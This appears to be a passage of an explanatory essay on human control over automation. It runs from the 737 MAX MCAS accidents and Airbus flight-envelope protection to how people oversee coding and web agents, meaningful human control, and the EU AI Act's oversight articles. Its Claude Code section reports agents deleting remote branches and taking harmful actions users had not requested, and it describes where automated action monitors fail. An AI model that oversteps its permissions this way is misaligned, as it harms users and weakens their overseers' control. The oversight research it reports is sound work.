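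Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, usually for three to seven seconds. Each time, the crew trimmed the nose back up, usually for about as long or longer. The captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, but he had to counter the same movement about every 15 seconds. He and the software interacted only through the stabiliser, and MCAS could not detect that he was opposing it.

Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for a checklist. The captain had asked for the steps that pilots must memorise for unreliable airspeed readings, but the first officer did not carry them out and took several minutes to find the page. The checklist that would have stopped MCAS was a different one, for a "runaway stabiliser", which tells pilots to use the cutout switches. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed, then started again after a pause. KNKT also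 thinks the noise of the shaking column may have masked the sound of the trim wheels, which spin whenever the stabiliser moves.

At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not explain that he had been trimming repeatedly to keep the nose up. The stabiliser was then at 5.4 on an indicator where each unit is one degree and 0 is fully nose-down.

| MCAS activation | Nose-down movement | First officer's nose-up trim | Indicator reading reached | Pull on the column |
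|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s in two presses | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |

MCAS moved the stabiliser for 23 seconds during these four activations, and the first officer trimmed against it for only ten. With the flaps up, his switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. He eventually pulled on the column with a force of about 47 kilograms, well above the 34 kilograms that regulations allow designers to demand for a short time. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK. The flight recorder stopped at 06:31:54, a second after MCAS activated again.

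### Causes beyond the software

MCAS acted on a false reading, and several people had missed chances to find the fault that caused it. KNKT concluded that the repair company Xtra Aerospace had most likely miscalibrated the vane's sensor. A switch on the company's test device could introduce such an error. The company had no written instructions for using the device, and the FAA's local office had not noticed that they were missing.

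An engineer in Denpasar fitted the sensor the day before the accident. He reported that it had passed its installation test, but he did not record the readings, and some of the photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft. American investigators and Boeing later established that the test would have detected a badly misaligned sensor, but KNKT could not confirm that the engineer had performed the test successfully.

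That evening, another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the same fault. The software activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the captain used the cutout switches. When he restored the power, the nose-down movements returned, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards he reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stall warning or his use of the cutout switches. The Jakarta engineers therefore worked on the air-pressure lines and an electrical connector, neither of which was the cause.

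The FAA took this earlier flight as evidence that an average crew without prior knowledge of MCAS could deal with the failure. That was generous, since it relied on one success by a crew with two advantages that the next crew lacked. The captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and as he reached for the handbook, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned him that the aircraft was diving.

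KNKT also criticised the accident crew. The first officer's training records included repeated difficulty handling the aircraft and an earlier failure to identify the right checklist. The captain did not clearly divide the work between them. Neither pilot declared an emergency, and air traffic control gave them eight heading changes while they were trying to understand the problem. Boeing and the FAA had also left a gap in the certification. Boeing had not updated the main safety document for the stabiliser when it raised the MCAS limit, so some FAA specialists may not have known about the change.

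*Lion Air Flight 610*, a summary by Molloy (2019), counts nine contributing factors in KNKT's report. A better-coordinated crew might well have saved the aircraft. But airlines employ pilots of varying skill, and Boeing's analysis depended on all of them responding correctly to a failure that the company had neither described to them nor fully tested.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure if they saw certain signs of a false reading. This gave pilots an official way to disconnect the system. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane showed 74.5 degrees and the right 15.3, according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings. The recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The pilots countered with their electric trim, worked through the checklist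 and disconnected the system with the cutout switches.

The procedure had a serious drawback, because the cutout switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. Pilots must then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which the Ethiopian crew found did not work. The FAA later had Boeing test the force needed to turn the wheel and concluded that it met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. Even so, a crew that cuts the power while the stabiliser is badly out of position loses its quickest way to correct it. The crew could stop the software but still needed time and a workable way to undo what it had done.

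Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian final report named only MCAS activation as the probable cause, and the American and French investigators, unusually, published separate comments. The American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate management of electric trim and engine thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. It also pointed to the airline's preparation of its crews and to an object that had struck the vane. Both accounts include MCAS, so they differ mainly over whether a crew error provoked by the software counts as a separate cause.

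### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and approved its return in November 2020. Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft doesn't meet the handling rules without it or a comparable system. But the company changed how MCAS limits the pilots.

First, the software now compares both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it leaves MCAS off and shows an alert, because with only two vanes the computer can't always determine which is wrong. On Flight 610, they differed by about 21 degrees. With MCAS off, the pilots lose the heavier feel of the column near a stall, but they can trim the aircraft without interference from a faulty sensor.

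The comparison would not help if both vanes were wrong by a similar amount, so Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation for each period of high angle of attack. Pilots can pause it with their trim switches, and when they let go it may finish the original movement but can no longer start a new one. In the earlier example, a pilot who reverses 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees ends up 1 degree out of position and can reduce that by pressing the switches again.

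The third change caps how far the software can move the stabiliser, based on the stabiliser's actual position. The old software added each movement to the last, regardless of that position. The new software stops while the elevators can still overcome the stabiliser. Pilots can therefore always control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone, even if they don't recognise the fault or find the right checklist. This is the most important protection for an ordinary crew, because their survival no longer depends on a quick diagnosis.

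Boeing also had the two flight control computers monitor each other's trim commands and shut down erroneous ones. It made the "AOA DISAGREE" message standard and revised or added eight emergency procedures. The FAA required American airline pilots to complete special training before flying the MAX again. The message, procedures and training give pilots the information they need to choose a response, but they would be a poor substitute for the cap.

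### Limits that pilots know about

Airbus aircraft also restrict their pilots, but openly. In normal operation, the computers of an Airbus A320 prevent the angle of attack from exceeding a set maximum, however far back the pilot pulls the sidestick. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection, where the envelope is the range of speeds and angles in which the aircraft can fly safely. The pilot gives up the ability to stall the aircraft and in return can pull hard in an emergency without judging exactly where the stall begins. Airbus describes this protection in its manuals, and pilots learn about it in training.

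Even so, pilots may not fully understand how such a limit works. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost nearly all thrust. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone on board survived. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* explains that when he pulled back on the sidestick to raise the nose for landing, the limit inhibited the nose-up movement. The aircraft's angle of attack rose from about 8 to 13 degrees in the final descent.

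The NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), found that Airbus pilots learned in training about the limit on the angle of attack, but not that the computers could also weaken their sidestick commands while that protection was active. The NTSB therefore recommended that airlines teach these pilots about the features that can affect how the aircraft's nose responds.

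A contributor to *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* (2017), a discussion on a pilots' forum, argues that Airbus should have changed the software as well. The contributor says the aircraft's nose was 9.5 degrees above the horizon at touchdown, slightly below the recommended 10 to 12, and wants the computers to stop damping the pilot's commands so close to the surface. A higher nose might have softened the impact. But a stall is hardest to survive near the surface, and a captain gliding at low speed would have had to avoid one without the computers' help.

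## Working with software agents

A software agent here means a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs or click through web pages for someone. The person gives up most choices about how to do the work and can then finish jobs that would otherwise take too long or need skills they lack. The agent has to stay within the person's instructions and permissions, and it depends on the person to know what the work is for. Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who had only minutes to work out what a hidden program was doing to their aircraft, people who work with software agents can usually read each command and undo most mistakes. But they may have to judge hundreds of commands a day.

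Most of the usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic can study far more sessions than outside researchers can, but it has a commercial interest in people letting its agent do more.

### Who decides what

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a language model to analyze transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

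On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. In terms of the three levels of autonomy, they kept control of most of the strategy and left most of the means to the agent. The agent still made nearly a third of the planning decisions, so it did more than carry out a finished plan.

Each instruction led the agent to take about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The number fell to about eight when people made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when the agent made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions. People who make most of the execution decisions get fewer actions from each instruction, although they may also be doing more delicate work.

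The agent did more per instruction for people who knew more about the task. In typical novice sessions, an instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not of programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

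Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up a five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 per cent more actions and 63 per cent more output, much less than the raw difference.

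Knowledge also helped people recover when things went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of those with novice users failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of the rest. The model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests a working knowledge of the problem is enough to steer the agent.

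### Approving actions, approving plans and interrupting

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent searched for matching branches on a remote server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

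With action approval, the agent pauses before each command that could change something, and the person allows or refuses it, as at level 5 of the ten-level scale. But to prevent this mistake, the person would have to notice that one command refers to the remote server, perhaps after allowing 40 harmless ones.

With plan approval, the agent describes its intended steps in ordinary language before acting. The person could catch the misunderstanding from a plan to "delete 30 old branches from the remote server" before the agent changed anything, but not from a plan to "delete old branches". The agent chooses the commands after the plan is approved, so approval protects the person only to the extent that the plan is specific.

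Monitoring, or supervisory control, lets the agent work without asking permission while the person watches and can interrupt. It works well for rewriting a paragraph or a function, because the person can restore the earlier version, but badly for deletions, which may finish before the person has read the command.

People tend to move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

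These two trends are consistent, because someone who approves every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction no matter who supervises. The figures also can't show how many mistakes people missed.

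People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The agent can therefore return a planning decision to the person before the person has noticed it. This is useful if the agent asks at the right moments, but the number of questions doesn't show whether it does.

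Monitoring also takes time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long, so most check now and then, and the agent can do a lot between checks.

### Why people approve nearly everything

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

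The high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. The rejected plans weren't necessarily bad either, since someone may send back a sensible plan to add a requirement. But the contrast suggests that people engage more with plans than with commands. People see a plan once, in words they understand, and it concerns decisions they mostly keep for themselves. Commands come up in the middle of the work, may be hard to read, and concern details people have already left to the agent.

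Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people were reading the permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

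The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, a language model that judges each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

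Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. A second reviewer adds little if they mostly catch what the first one catches.

People also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

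The artificial setting probably made the testers less likely to notice the dangerous command. They had less reason to read a prompt than someone protecting their employer's customer records, because they had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. The study is therefore good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing, but 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often developers notice one in their own work.

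The check's 89 per cent also doesn't show how often it blocks harmless actions, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having approved the action. Such cases are harder to judge than the testers' commands because the action may be acceptable if the user did ask for it.

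Evidence from real work also favours the automated check. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

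Anthropic compares the check with typical users rather than careful ones. It conceded in its earlier post that replacing careful manual approval with the check is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the software returns control to the person

On 14 August, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In this arrangement, which Anthropic calls auto mode, the check approves actions instead of the person. It processes the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

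When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to answer, it stops.

This is a rule for changing roles, and its two limits detect different kinds of trouble. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the check keeps wrongly blocking a legitimate request. The limit of 20 catches problems more spread out. If the check blocked every tenth action, the agent would never reach three blocks in a row, but it would reach 20 after 200 actions. False alarms alone would seldom trigger this limit, because at a rate of 0.4 per cent, 20 of them would take about 5,000 actions on average.

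Claude Code and the search robot's switching software both respond to a symptom without identifying its cause, but in Claude Code, repeated trouble gives control to the person. Unlike with the negotiating search robot, persistence doesn't override the check.

The user may come back poorly prepared because they haven't followed the session for an hour, and the first request they see may concern the action that the agent and the check disagreed about. A driver who has been watching a film is in a similar position when they have to take over from the car. But unlike the car, the coding agent can wait, so the user has time to read what happened. They can also tell from the change of mode that something is wrong, which they couldn't tell from an ordinary prompt. The rule's value depends on whether people read these prompts more carefully than the usual ones, which would be worth testing.

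### When web users step in

The Claude Code data shows how often people interrupt but little about what they do next, which Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded step by step in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent in their web browser, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own choice. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On people's own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9.

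People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get an agent out of a loop, and to operate menus and other page elements that it couldn't. They also stepped in because they discovered what they wanted by watching the agent. Someone who had asked for toothpaste might not realise that the brand mattered until the agent picked the wrong one. Better instructions can't prevent all such interventions, because the person doesn't yet know what to ask for.

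To measure whether people then gave control back, the researchers calculated a handback rate:

handback rate = interventions after which the agent acted again ÷ all interventions

Someone who stepped in five times and let the agent resume four times has a rate of 0.8. Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups based on this rate and on how often, how much and how late they intervened. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier, for short periods, and consistently handed control back.

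The groups are useful descriptions, but the researchers set the sorting method to find four, and with 20 people each group averages only five. The measures also overlap. Someone who intervenes at the last step leaves the agent nothing more to do, so late interventions lower the handback rate almost automatically.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would intervene, so that an agent could ask for help only at those moments. The best model was right on 85.3 per cent of steps, but a rule that always predicted no intervention would have been right just as often, because people intervened on only about one step in seven. The published rates imply that the model correctly predicted about eight of the 37 interventions in the test and predicted about eight more that did not happen.

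Even so, 16 people who used an agent with this kind of prediction rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier one. Only four of the 16 had used both, and people were not randomly assigned to the two agents. People may also have liked being asked less often, and an agent that rarely asks can still miss most of the points at which its user would have wanted a say.

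### Editing the same canvas

When a person takes over a browser from an agent and later hands it back, the two are trading control. In a shared document or drawing, they can share control instead. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with professional designers using Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps.

In the first study, ten designers watched an agent build a page step by step on their canvas. Seeing its progress made them want to join in. But the agent couldn't tell their changes from its own, so it sometimes misread or reversed their edits. Designers who experienced this were still free to edit, but they stopped intervening while the agent worked because its responses made editing pointless.

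The researchers therefore built a second agent, Cleo, which keeps separate records of what it and the user have done. If the user's edits conflict with its plan or suggest a new direction, it changes the plan. Otherwise it treats them as the user's own work and leaves them alone. Twelve designers used Cleo for two tasks, and the next day they explained their behaviour while watching recordings. The researchers classified what the designers did during 255 turns, many of which included more than one kind of behaviour:

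| What the designer did while Cleo worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the same design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave new spoken instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

Designers who worked alongside Cleo sometimes finished a part it had not yet reached, or copied its unfinished work to develop separately. They also sometimes changed one element to show Cleo what they wanted, because moving a button is easier than describing where it should go. An edit can therefore both advance the work and signal intent, like a push on the shared table.

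Designers chose between these behaviours partly based on what else they had to do. Those absorbed in their own work left Cleo alone, while those with nothing else to do were more likely to join in. Designers who did not yet know what Cleo could do tended to watch first, even when they saw something they might have corrected.

This explains how the designers used a good partner, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that simultaneous editing produced better designs. The risks were also low, since a misjudged edit on a canvas wastes only a few minutes. Two partners changing the same live database could do real damage.

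### Changing the task halfway

An interruption is useful only if the agent changes course properly. Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) with six language models and 165 web tasks. A simulated user gave an instruction, then added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail when the agent was about 60 per cent of the way through the steps it would otherwise have taken.

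When the message added a requirement, the success rate within 30 further actions ranged from about 23 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to about 55 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Most successes came within the first ten actions.

In one case, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey should start at a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. Someone who read only the acknowledgement would have believed the interruption had worked. To close the communication loop, the agent therefore has to update the work it has already done as well as its reply.

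Not all of these failures came from the interruption. Zou and colleagues compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the extra information, not with agents that had the full instruction from the beginning, so some tasks may have been too hard either way. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better. The study does show that people who can interrupt an agent can't always redirect it. For an urgent problem, stopping the agent altogether is safer than sending it a correction.

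A user who stops an agent may lose good work along with the bad. In interviews for Yan, Lei and colleagues' *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents said that if they let a misguided agent continue, its errors could spread, but if they restarted it, they lost the steps it had got right.

VibeTrace, a research system, draws the agent's actions as a branching diagram called an execution trace. The user can go back to any earlier step, give a new instruction there and let the agent continue along a new branch. One participant asked for an app that suggests meals, and the agent built it in a visual style he didn't want. He returned to the step just before building began and told the agent to settle the design with him first. The agent kept the list of features they had agreed on and asked him several questions about style. The system then saved the lesson as a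 reusable instruction, and on a later project the agent asked about design before building.

In a controlled test, 20 people answered ten questions about recorded sessions, five with the diagram and five with an ordinary text log. With the diagram, they were right 95 per cent of the time and took 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76 per cent and 99.7 seconds with the log. This is good evidence that the diagram helps people find out what an agent did and where it went wrong. It doesn't show that the diagram helps them steer better, because participants answered multiple-choice questions and didn't steer an agent. Eight experienced users did steer agents with the full system and rated it highly, but that test had no comparison condition.

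Branching can take an agent back to an earlier point in its work, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. When an action can't be undone, the person has to have a say before the agent takes it.

### Allocating authority

In November 2026, researchers from the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) community, which was studying cooperation between people and software long before language models, published a report on agentic AI. Its chapter *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that users usually state the result they want much more clearly than the authority they are granting. Someone may let an agent gather information but expect to make any important decision themselves, and may not say so because a human assistant would probably have understood.

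The chapter's example is an assistant that manages someone's calendar. It may be fine for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. Asking about everything would save the user little effort, but an assistant that never asks will sooner or later overstep. Mirsky and colleagues want agents to choose between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. They point to older research on this choice, which weighs the quality of each party's decisions against delay and the effort of coordinating.

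As a made-up example of such a calculation, suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the user would agree to cancel a meeting, and a wrong cancellation would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm of acting without asking is then 10 units. If a question takes up time and attention that the user values at 2 units, the assistant should ask. If it is equally sure about a routine appointment, where a mistake would do only 5 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.5 units, so it should go ahead.

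This assumes that the user reads the question. If they notice only 13.6 per cent of mistakes, as the testers did, asking about the important meeting prevents an expected loss of just 1.36 units, less than the loss caused by asking. The assistant should still leave the meeting alone until the user has considered the matter, or include the cancellation in a plan for the week, where the user is more likely to look at it properly. Mirsky and colleagues point out more generally that referring a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

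The chapter also recommends letting users limit an agent's choices without specifying every action, for instance by restricting which tools it may use and how far the task extends. The agent's software should keep track of who is responsible for each part of the work and what each party has promised, so that when something fails, it can consult the right person instead of trying again. The chapter reports no experiments and warns that guarantees from the older models may fail when an agent misunderstands ordinary language or a tool behaves unexpectedly. It is firmer that an agent must respect the limits its user has chosen, even though it may learn how to earn more freedom from that user.

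## Meaningful human control in ethics and law

Someone who approves a software agent's fiftieth command without reading it takes part in the decision but doesn't control it. This difference matters most with weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The campaign group Article 36 argued that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but engineers couldn't work out from it what to build.

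Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They start from the ways a person can be present without being in control. A person may influence one part of a system but not the part that does the harm. They may have too little information or too few options, for instance if their whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. They may also help to cause the outcome without understanding what the system can do. A law can still name this person as responsible, but criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so the blame may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody can properly answer for the harm.

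### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may know they should go outside to help a stranger and still be unable to, so their decision doesn't respond to the reason. Someone who has been brainwashed responds to reasons, but the reasons are another person's. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's adaptation, an autonomous system is part of the process through which people decide and act, so it should meet similar conditions.

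The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. To test this, one asks what the system would do if the reasons or facts were different. For example, image-recognition software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record therefore doesn't show that a system meets the condition. The search robot's motion error had the same weakness.

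The reasons a system tracks don't have to be its operator's. A car that keeps to the speed limit when its driver is in a hurry tracks the reasons of the legislators who set the limit, so a system can be under meaningful human control even when it refuses its user's commands. A system under such control can also do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons, and the commander is culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons count. Allowing this disagreement is a practical weakness, because a designer can nearly always find somebody whose reasons the system tracks.

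The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

One person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition. The 737 MAX came close to this, since the engineers who knew about its software relied on pilots who did not. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do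 what they ought to do. Designers must not make this check unduly difficult.

### A driver with too little time

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work on. One of their examples is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, although the driver must supervise it throughout. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy. The car doesn't monitor the driver, and it requests help with a message and a loud sound.

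Suppose this car is travelling at 100 km/h towards cones that close its lane, and it alerts the driver 1.5 seconds before it reaches them. The driver has about 42 metres in which to take over, but the average take-over in experiments took about 76. The law holds the driver responsible for the resulting crash.

**A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which their automation can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which it ought to work, just as a hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. The manufacturer would have to decide whether a car that recognises cones late should drive itself near roadworks. If not, the software should prevent it from doing so, as flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within its limits. The researchers expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, so people have to judge when to depart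 from them and whether to use the automation at all.

**Compatible representations.** The driver and the car need compatible representations of the task, each other's limits and who is in control. After seeing the advertising and spending an uneventful hour on the road, the driver may believe that the car will deal with the cones. The software relies on an alert driver being ready to steer, but it has no information about the driver's state.

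**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this ordering from Flemisch and others:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver who is warned too late to avoid cones in the road has the authority to turn the wheel at any time and bears full responsibility, but lacks the ability to avoid them. The manufacturer can give the driver that ability by warning earlier and checking that the driver is alert, or it can accept responsibility for such crashes itself.

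**Links between the machine's actions and human decisions.** An engineer or manager chose how late the warning could come. That person should have known then that the choice was a moral one, and investigators should be able to find the decision after the crash. Without this requirement, the most visible human decision is the driver's failure to steer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is probably more demanding than the original tracing condition.

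Researchers in several disciplines arrived at the properties through discussion, not by testing whether they make systems safer. Of these, the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility is the most useful in this example, because it shows what is wrong even though the driver has every formal power over the car.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these ideas into law for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a provider must enable the overseers to:

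- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates certain serious risks, it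 must notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.

In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' other example, an employer's software scores video interviews and automatically lists the candidates who pass. Nobody gets an explanation of the scores. A manager who signs off the list can reject someone on it but never sees the people the software has already rejected, so can't correct a wrongful rejection. To meet Article 14, the provider would probably have to give the manager a way to interpret the scores and reverse a rejection. The employer would have to give the manager the time and authority to do so.

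The article does less to ensure that oversight works. It requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, but people can be aware of this bias and still trust software too much.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each would catch 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 64 per cent. If the same resemblance fools both, the second person adds much less. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

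### When the duties begin

None of these duties applied at the end of 2026. They were due to start for most high-risk systems that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

| System | Start of the high-risk duties |
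|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the first two dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. But other systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs the interview software in November 2027 could keep using it for years without these duties. The amendments also relaxed a general obligation on companies to ensure that staff understand AI, and now only require measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still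 requires trained overseers.

Article 14 also has less direct effect on cars, aircraft and industrial robots than its wording suggests. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, and the AI Act requires the officials who write those rules to take its high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, which includes many robots, into the same group. An assistive arm sold as a medical device could still come under Article 14 directly.

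### Should people always lead?

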